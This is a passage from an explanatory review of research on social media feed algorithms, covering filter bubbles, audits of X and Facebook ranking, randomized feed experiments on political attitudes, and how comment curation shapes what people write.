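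In Pariser's best-known example, two people searched Google for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill. According to WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, one got information about the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got stock tips. Two searches cannot show how common such differences were, and Google later gave less weight to personal data. The example also doesn't show that search results matched people's opinions, because neither person necessarily saw an opinion they shared. They saw different aspects of the same company, which is closer to attribute agenda-setting.

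### Why studies of echo chambers disagree

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies published up to the end of 2023. Of these, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the studies' methods.

In 85 of the studies, researchers analysed records of what people did on platforms. They typically drew a network linking users who reposted each other or liked the same pages, used software to find clusters, and checked whether the members of each cluster leaned the same way politically, which they usually did. Another 20 studies were surveys, most of which asked about people's whole media diet, including television and newspapers. The surveys mostly found that people came across a variety of views.

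Network analysis and surveys can describe the same person differently and both be right. Someone may repost only left-wing accounts but also read a conservative newspaper and watch the evening news. The network analysis would put this person in a left-wing cluster, while the survey would show a mix of news sources.

Even on one platform, the result can depend on which connections between users researchers count. One study in the review found separate political communities among Catalan members of parliament on Twitter when it mapped their relations, but not when it mapped their retweets. Another found that reposting on Weibo was associated with polarisation, and commenting with consensus.

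Each method also has biases. Records of activity overrepresent the most active and partisan users. They can also lead to circular reasoning if researchers infer people's politics from the accounts they follow and then find that people follow accounts with similar politics. In surveys, people forget what they saw and may exaggerate how varied it was. Findings also varied by country, and 54 of the studies covered the United States. Studies there and in Britain found echo chambers more often than studies in Germany, France or the Netherlands, perhaps because American society was already more divided.

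The count of 76 to 26 is weak evidence about filter bubbles in particular. Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both filter bubbles and echo chambers, and a cluster of like-minded users can form because people choose whom to follow. They also searched for the two metaphors but not for terms such as "recommendation algorithms", so they probably missed audits that don't use the metaphors.

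### Separating the algorithm from its users

Research on YouTube shows why this distinction matters. Studies summarised by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many people had previously believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme political videos. An audit using automated accounts, included in Hartmann and colleagues' review, found that YouTube amplified extreme content, while Reddit and the social network Gab did not. These findings are compatible because automated accounts can show what the software offers to someone who keeps watching such videos, but not how many people do so or how they found the first one.

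On Twitter and X, researchers can compare the ranked feed with the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Both reflect the person's choice of accounts, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the ranking. The comparison is imperfect because people also follow accounts they found through the ranked feed.

Two audits found that the ranking favoured a user's own side. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used automated accounts on X during that year's American presidential election. The leading liberal voices appeared over 50% more than the baseline in left-leaning accounts' feeds, and the leading conservative voices did the same in right-leaning accounts' feeds. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) studied real users. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter gave a 21.8% boost to posts from far-left accounts they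 followed and reduced the visibility of posts from right-leaning accounts by 11.2%. With so few participants, the reduction could be due to chance.

These results support the claim that software shows people content they agree with. Two other studies, which looked at values and stated preferences instead of political leaning, complicate that claim.

### When the feed conflicts with users' values

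*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and installed a browser extension that recorded their ranked "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model identified the values each post expressed.

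The researchers could then check which posts from followed accounts the ranking promoted, and whether those posts expressed the values the user cared about. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between Democrats and Republicans. But among those posts, the ranking tended to promote ones that conflicted with users' values (−0.150). The conflict was much greater for Democrats.

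| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the feed | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Liked by the user | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted what fitted their values, but they were less selective about what they replied to. Although replies made up only 6.8% of their reactions, X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a feedback loop in which a Democrat replies to an objectionable post, the software predicts that this person will reply to similar posts, and it shows more of them.

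This explanation is plausible but untested. The figures for replies seem to rest on about 65 replies, out of 961 reactions from 149 people in the 24-hour records. Another possible explanation is that the feed promoted popular posts. The posts that got the most engagement across X were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats', so such a feed could conflict with Democrats' values even if Democrats never replied to anything.

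The difference between the parties seems better supported than the claim about Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199), but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). Even the larger correlations are weak, so many promoted posts must have matched the values of the people who saw them. Participants also misjudged the feed, as members of both parties believed, on average, that it promoted values slightly in line with their own.

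This can fit with the audits in which the feed favoured a user's own side, because the periods and methods differ and because a post from a political ally can express values the user ranks low. For example, a left-wing account that demands punishment for a politician is on a Democrat's side, but its post expresses respect for rules, which this Democrat may care about less than helping people. Epstein and colleagues found that X promoted posts about security, tradition and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others.

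X has since changed its ranking. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that X had started giving predicted replies 15 times as much weight on friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. This supports the explanation based on replies, but an audit would be needed to confirm X's own account of its success.

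### What users say they want to see

People do not necessarily dislike a post that conflicts with their values. To ask people directly what they thought of posts, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

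The results are in standard deviations, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Ranked feed compared with newest first | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
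| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they wanted to see the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. People evidently did not always want to see the tweets that held their attention, at least in politics.

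Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Contrary to the usual filter-bubble story, engagement-based ranking exposed people to opponents they would rather have avoided, and a feed of the tweets they said they wanted would have been closer to a bubble. But Milli and colleagues could rearrange only about 20 tweets per person, half of them from the engagement-based feed. With more to choose from, people might have picked civil tweets from the other side.

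A feed based on values could create the same problem. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.06) between how such feeds and engagement-based ones rank posts, which means the two would order a random pair of posts the same way about 53% of the time. Epstein told 404 Media that designers would need to watch for "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that match their values.

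Epstein and colleagues used a browser extension, as did Milli and colleagues. Di Marco and colleagues point out that this method covers mobile phones poorly and includes only people willing to install the software. Milli and colleagues' participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

### A political tilt is not a filter bubble

Ranking can also favour one party across a whole platform. The best-known evidence comes from Twitter, and is now mainly of historical interest because the platform's owner and algorithm have since changed. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to study tweets by politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020.

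The researchers measured amplification by comparing how many people saw a tweet in each group. A score of 0% means the ranked feed made no difference, and 100% means it doubled the audience. In six of the countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%. In Britain, Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to what many people expected.

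Huszár and colleagues found no link between a politician's party and how much ranking increased that politician's audience. Overlapping audiences can explain how parties could still gain different amounts. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, who each reach 100 different people, so each party reaches 200. Ranking then doubles each politician's audience to 200. If one party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, the party's total audience hasn't grown. If the other party's politicians still reach different people, its total audience has doubled to 400.

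The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because people on the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked one. It also cannot show why the right gained more. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an analysis of real users' feeds from February 2023, again found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility. But two other explanations fitted the gains better: these accounts may have posted more agitating content, or received more attention from Elon Musk, who by then owned Twitter.

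Neither study shows that ranking limited people to posts they agreed with. If a feed shows everyone more right-wing posts, conservatives see more that they agree with, but liberals see more that they disagree with.

### From one feed to public debate

Even a one-sided feed may narrow a person's exposure only slightly. Suppose 80% of the political posts in someone's feed agree with them, but the feed supplies only a quarter of their political news and the rest of that news is evenly balanced. Then 57.5% of the political news they see agrees with them, compared with 80% for someone who gets all their political news from the feed. This is why surveys of whole media diets find fewer echo chambers than studies of a single platform.

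The last step, from individual exposure to a divided public debate, has the least evidence. Hartmann and colleagues found few studies of whether whole platforms had split into isolated communities. Most research on polarisation was correlational, so it could not show whether echo chambers cause polarisation or result from it.

Ranking can also change public debate while people still see both sides. In a hypothetical city, a chronological feed of 20 posts might contain four about street cameras, two on each side, and four about schools. Posts about cameras attract furious replies, so a feed ranked by engagement shows 12 of them, six on each side, and none about schools. Supporters and opponents of the cameras see the same feed, and half of the camera posts contradict their views. An audit of political balance would find no problem, even though schools have disappeared from the discussion.

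In this example, the feed sets the agenda for a divided public without putting anyone in a filter bubble. It meets both of Sunstein's conditions, since people encounter views they did not choose and share an experience with their opponents. Sunstein valued the lead story on the evening news because it created a "shared focus of attention" for millions. A quarrel that software pushes to the top of everyone's feed can do the same, though no editor has judged it important.

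Audits that classify posts by party, tone or values can miss a feed's influence on the agenda, because detecting it means counting issues. *Platform architecture is associated with the form and breadth of public engagement* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from China. It found that users of the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu who relied more on algorithmic feeds were also more engaged with educational issues. But people who already cared about education may have used the feeds more.

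## Whether feed algorithms change political priorities and opinions

Audits record only what a feed shows people. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether feeds change people's political priorities and opinions by randomly assigning different feeds to real users and surveying them afterwards. Several large experiments found no change in political attitudes, while more recent ones found small changes.

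### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments on both platforms. Users who agreed to take part received altered feeds, usually for three months, and answered surveys about politics. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, but they depended on the company's software and data.

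Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, tested the effect of post order most directly. From 24 September to 23 December, they replaced some users' ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer posts with insults or slurs, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their political knowledge, polarisation on issues and affective polarisation (the gap between warmth towards their own party and towards the other one) did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the ranked feed.

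A companion experiment tested whether echo chambers affect people's political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Among 23,377 users, the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, views of the candidates and belief in false claims. The posts that filled the gap came mostly from sources that leaned neither way, so participants did not see much more from the other side.

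Nyhan and colleagues also examined the feeds of all adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones, but only about one user in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed.

Other experiments in the series removed particular kinds of content.

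- Reshared posts. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists a paper whose title reports that reshares "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".
- Political advertisements. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the advertisements from some of their feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarisation.
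- Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut exposure to them by about 70% and again found no measurable effects, even among people who had seen a lot of such content before.

The removal of untrustworthy sources was a smaller change than the 70% figure suggests. It affected about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher there. Rizoiu adds that a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, so the experiment did not remove sources they had missed.

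### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Guess and colleagues meant to compare the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary algorithm, but Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking during the experiment to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

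Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from early November. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. To see how much the measures could matter, set the chronological feed's share at 100, which puts the ranked feed's at about 59. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout, then without them it would have been

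59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

Without the measures, the difference between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 41%, so the measures would explain nearly half of it. This estimate probably overstates their effect, because the drop began almost six weeks into a 13-week experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. But a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect.

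*Science*, which had published the original study, ran the critique in September 2024 with an editorial and a reply from the study's authors, Courthouse News reported. The editorial argued that the emergency changes had probably influenced the results, according to an account from the London School of Economics.

The critique most weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from untrustworthy sources, since Meta's temporary changes may have supplied much of that protection. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, but limits it to the effect of replacing an unusually cautious algorithm with chronological order, which did not detectably change people's politics. Replacing the everyday algorithm might have changed them, though nothing in the critique suggests that it would.

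Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, described the academics' position as "independence by permission". Researchers who want to avoid that position have to run experiments without the platform's help.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", which made such an experiment possible. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who completed both surveys had all been using X at least several times a month.

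Of these participants, 3,759 (76%) had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, and 1,206 (24%) the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one for each group, in which Gauthier and colleagues compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
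|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. (Some differences do not match the percentages exactly because of rounding.)

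The Republican issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, and the score seems to move in steps of a third, so it may count how many of a person's top three issues were Republican ones. If so, an increase of 4.7 points is equivalent to about one participant in seven replacing one non-Republican issue in their top three with a Republican one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

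Switching on the algorithmic feed raised a broader measure of conservative priorities by 0.11 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who switched would have more conservative priorities than a random person who didn't 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed made no difference. Because testing many outcomes can produce false positives, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction.

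Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation. The University of St. Gallen's research summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer to change.

Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and a small sample cannot be the reason. Three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment as in the half that switched it on, so an opposite effect of the same size would almost certainly have shown up.

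### Why switching it off might change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

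People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow some of the accounts it promoted. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the switchers followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. This also changed the switchers' chronological feeds, which show posts from the accounts a person follows. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

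Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to. Most participants had used the ranked feed before the study began, so it may already have influenced them, and seven weeks of chronological order did not remove those accounts.

The groups' priorities fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave Republican issues 42.5% of their priorities. Those who had started on the ranked feed gave those issues 43% or 44%, whichever feed they used during the study. The newcomers seem to have caught up with the long-term users, although people who choose different feeds may also differ in their politics.

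The evidence on following is weaker than the evidence on opinions. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. The difference between 8.0% and 11.7% therefore comes to about ten people. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to follow an account, so they cannot show that following made the new opinions last. People may keep a new opinion for more than seven weeks whatever their feed contains.

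Other research offers some indirect support. Gauthier and colleagues note that paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, though the result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

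### Limits and expert criticism

The positive results come from the quarter of participants who had turned the algorithm off before the study began. They were slightly older than the others, were more likely to be white and to have a degree, and used X more often. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the two groups similar in these respects, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits. For example, people who turn the algorithm off may want more control over what they read, and might react more strongly to losing it.

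Republicans and independents appear to account for the effect, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The ranked feed increased conservatives' share of political posts for both groups, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for the others. Democrats responded less despite the larger increase, which suggests that the posts influenced people who were already receptive. However, the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

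Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected comments from four academics not involved in the study. All of them considered it rigorous but disputed some interpretations of it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist in Rome, thinks the algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in that place and period happened to be conservative content. The data fit this view, since posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. But the experiment measured the algorithm's effects, not the reasons for its design, and its results are equally compatible with a deliberate preference for conservative content.

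Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist in Madrid, pointed out that the study covers frequent users, so its results cannot be used to predict how the algorithm would affect someone new to X. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, noted that a seven-week study is weak evidence about the effects of years of use. X has also rewritten its ranking since 2023, so the effect today could be larger or smaller, or favour the other side.

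### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it cannot show which posts matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content in the feed. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

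In the summer before the 2024 election, researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. A browser extension sent each person's ranked feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as polarising. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

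For the first three days of the ten-day study, the extension left every feed unchanged. For the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones that matched the participant's politics in the other. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

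| | Exposure to polarising posts | Warmth towards the other party afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 degrees |
| Posts added | +23% | −2.5 degrees |

The effects were similar for both parties. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X. Participants who saw more polarising posts also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

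Surprisingly, a 23% increase had as much effect as a 91% decrease. If warmth depended only on the number of polarising posts, adding posts should have had about a quarter of the effect of removing them. The estimate is imprecise enough to allow for that, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.8 degrees. Unfamiliar posts may also make more of an impression than the absence of familiar ones.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The comparison doesn't show how long the effects last. Participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so the warmer feelings may have faded within a week.

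### Five new rankings on three platforms

The largest independent experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), lasted much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. Researchers competed to design feeds that would improve relations between political opponents, and the team tested three of the entries along with two designs of its own. A browser extension applied these five designs to Facebook, Reddit and X for most of the 9,386 participants, while a control group of 2,729 kept the normal rankings.

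Two of the five rankings promoted posts and comments that expressed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced some political posts, one with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and the other with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

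Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Only two rankings had a statistically significant effect individually: the one that also demoted insults and outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). The estimates for the other three were also reductions.

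The gap narrowed partly because participants felt less warmly towards their own party, which some people would not consider an improvement. Trust in other people rose slightly, but empathy for opponents and support for political violence did not detectably change. Adding news did not improve participants' knowledge of it. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Stray and colleagues consider their 1.5 degrees similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 and take this as a sign that the findings replicate. But the 2.1 degrees covers only feelings towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees combines feelings towards both parties. The later study's effect on feelings towards the other party alone must therefore be smaller than 1.5 degrees.

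The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone on every device might have more effect, as Stray and colleagues expect. Many participants also dropped out of the surveys. The last survey, in January 2025, received 3,739 responses.

### YouTube's recommendations

Experiments on YouTube provide more evidence about what people watch than about what they think. Stray and colleagues cite one such experiment, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), whose title summarizes its main finding. They group it with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, and they consider this group inconclusive and possibly a poor guide to ordinary use. Although a simulation can control every recommendation, it cannot reproduce the subscriptions and habits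 that a viewer builds up over years.

Another experiment they cite nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news, which increased the amount and diversity of news people watched. Gauthier and colleagues also conclude that research on YouTube, including a study that used automated accounts, found little evidence of filter bubbles. So recommendations can change what people watch, but an effect on their politics has been harder to detect.

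### Why the results fit together

| Experiment | What changed | Participants | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed switched off | Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | One third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users, 2020 | 3 months | None detected |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | 70% less from untrustworthy sources | Nearly 16,000 Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 | 3 months | None detected |
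| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched off | 3,759 X users, 2023 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched on | 1,206 X users, 2023 | 7 weeks | Priorities 0.11 standard deviations more conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Polarising posts moved down or added | 1,256 X users, 2024 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards opponents |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Up to 6 months | Affective polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |

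Two teams switched off a ranked feed for people who were used to it, and neither found an effect. An effect on priorities did appear when a ranked feed was switched on for people who had not been using one, a change that none of the Meta experiments tested.

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found, which was less than a quarter of that size. "No measurable effect" in a study of this kind means that any effect was probably small.

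Political posts made up 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, compared with about half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded. The two teams classified posts differently, but a gap that wide is probably real, so a Facebook experiment had much less political content to rearrange. Opinions may also have been harder to change in the last weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign than in the summer of 2023.

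Finally, a change of feed can have effects that cancel out. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed showed people more political content and, on Facebook, less incivility. If the extra political content made people more hostile to opponents and the drop in incivility made them less hostile, average hostility might not change. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this by changing only the posts they expected to polarise.

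Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, adds that ranking could be harmful even if results on persuasion are mixed, because it may also change what people post.

### Priorities as evidence of agenda-setting

X users' ranking of policy areas is the outcome in these experiments that comes closest to what agenda-setting theory describes. The results on Trump and Ukraine are closer to persuasion, since they concern which side people take.

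The study by Gauthier and colleagues only partly matches agenda-setting theory. They scored priorities by party, so they measured whether people's agendas became more Republican, not whether they changed at all. If the feed had raised the priority of one Republican issue and one Democratic issue, the two shifts could have cancelled out in the score. Their main analysis also sorted posts by political leaning and type of account, not by subject, so it cannot show that people gave immigration a higher priority because they had seen more posts about it, as a classic agenda-setting study would try to do.

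Even so, this is the best experimental evidence that a platform's ranking can change what users consider important.

### Small effects in a large electorate

About 21% of American adults use X, or some 54 to 55 million people, according to Pew Research Center figures that the philosopher Belén Laspra quoted to Science Media Centre Spain. Suppose that the ranked feed changed one of the top three priorities of one user in seven, as the 4.7-point increase suggests. That would be

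0.21 × 1/7 = 0.03

or 3% of all adults. If one in 20 of those people then voted differently (an invented figure, since the experiment did not measure votes), the feed would have changed the votes of 0.15% of adults. That could decide a very close election, but very few elections are that close.

The calculation probably overstates the direct effect, because the participants used X more than many of its users. It also assumes that people who have always used the ranked feed respond like those who had turned it off. A change in priorities does not necessarily help the party associated with the issue, since a voter who starts to worry about inflation, for example, may blame whoever is in office.

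The shift of 0.11 standard deviations is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a minority moved a lot and most people did not move. These two cases would affect an election differently, but the sample was too small to tell which occurred.

The experiments may miss part of a feed's influence because they compare people who live in the same country at the same time. If a feed promotes posts about immigration so heavily that journalists and candidates start to talk about it, people in the control group will also hear about it on television or from friends. The difference between the groups will then shrink even though the feed's total influence has grown. King and colleagues' study of news articles avoided this problem by comparing weeks instead of people. A platform could test its ranking in the same way, but outside researchers cannot.

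## How curation changes what people write

Suppose an editor keeps pinning long, careful comments, and a month later comments throughout the discussion are longer and more careful. Imitation, reward, or withdrawal could explain the change. Readers may have imitated the comments they saw at the top. Commenters whom the editor picked may have liked the attention and written more in the same style. Or people who write short, angry comments may have left after noticing that the editor never picked theirs.

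Imitation can happen within minutes, because a person only has to read the top comments before adding one. Adjusting to feedback or giving up takes longer, because people first have to see how their own comments did. Those who give up do so because they feel ignored, though people may also fall silent because they feel outnumbered, as the spiral of silence predicts.

### Imitating the comments at the top

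The best evidence of imitation comes from a test on public Facebook pages in the summer of 2016. Berry and Taylor (2017), in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, randomly varied whether viewers saw comments ranked by other users' feedback or newest first by default. The test covered 25.9 million people and 6.7 million posts. To measure quality, 23 raters judged whether comments in a sample of 100,000 contributed to the discussion, and software learned to predict their judgments.

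Ranking comments by feedback raised the average predicted quality of the top comments from 0.20 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw this ranking wrote about as many comments as people who didn't, but each comment was 50% more likely to count as high quality.

The same people seem to have written better, rather than better writers commenting more. Berry and Taylor checked this with people who had written at least ten comments in the previous two weeks. Quality rose among both habitually good and habitually poor writers, and neither group commented much more or less than usual.

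People who saw the top comments first did not copy their wording. On average, their comments were 5% less similar to the top comments than those of people who saw the newest first, although the best writers' comments became more similar. Berry and Taylor think that good comments at the top show people what kind of comment is normal there.

Facebook users also often comment with only a friend's name, to alert the friend to a post. These comments count as low quality, and sorting by newest shows many of them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people copying this habit less because they saw it less, rather than from people imitating good arguments. The test also didn't measure which side comments took.

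### What a pick does for its author

A pick rewards one commenter and sets an example for the rest. *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement* (Wang and Diakopoulos, 2021) tests for both effects in 13.2 million comments that the newspaper published between 2007 and 2015. Software scored a comment's quality by estimating the probability that moderators would pick it. Typical scores were 0.47 for picks and 0.33 for other comments.

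Among the 117,701 people who received at least one pick, the median quality score was 0.353 for the comment before the first pick and 0.363 for the one after it. That rise is about 7% of the gap between a typical pick and a typical comment that wasn't picked. By the sixth comment after the pick, quality was back to its earlier level. A second pick brought no statistically detectable rise, and a third brought a rise of only 0.004.

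Wang and Diakopoulos describe these results as correlations, and the method itself could produce a small rise. The comment before someone's first pick cannot have been a pick, whereas the comment after it could be one. This would also help explain why later picks seem to have less effect, because the comment before a second pick can itself be a pick.

They also compared each first pick with an equally high-scoring comment by someone who was never picked. The unpicked commenters' next comments were slightly worse. But this group excludes anyone who later improved enough to earn a pick, so it probably looks worse than a fair comparison group would.

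The evidence that picks serve as examples is weaker still. Replies to picks scored slightly higher than replies to other comments (0.298 against 0.289). Most of this difference was associated with the quality of the comment itself, and the badge added only 0.0016. Thoughtful people may also prefer to answer thoughtful comments, in which case neither the comment nor its badge improved their writing.

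Picks may have more effect on how often people comment. In the Center for Media Engagement's study of the same newspaper, people posted an average of 3.1 comments in the 30 days before a pick and 4.0 in the 30 days after. For a first recommendation from another reader, the average rose from 0.2 to 2.1. The second comparison is misleading because 79% of commenters received a recommendation at some point, many of them presumably on their first comment, when they had no earlier comments to count.

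### Discussions with and without featured comments

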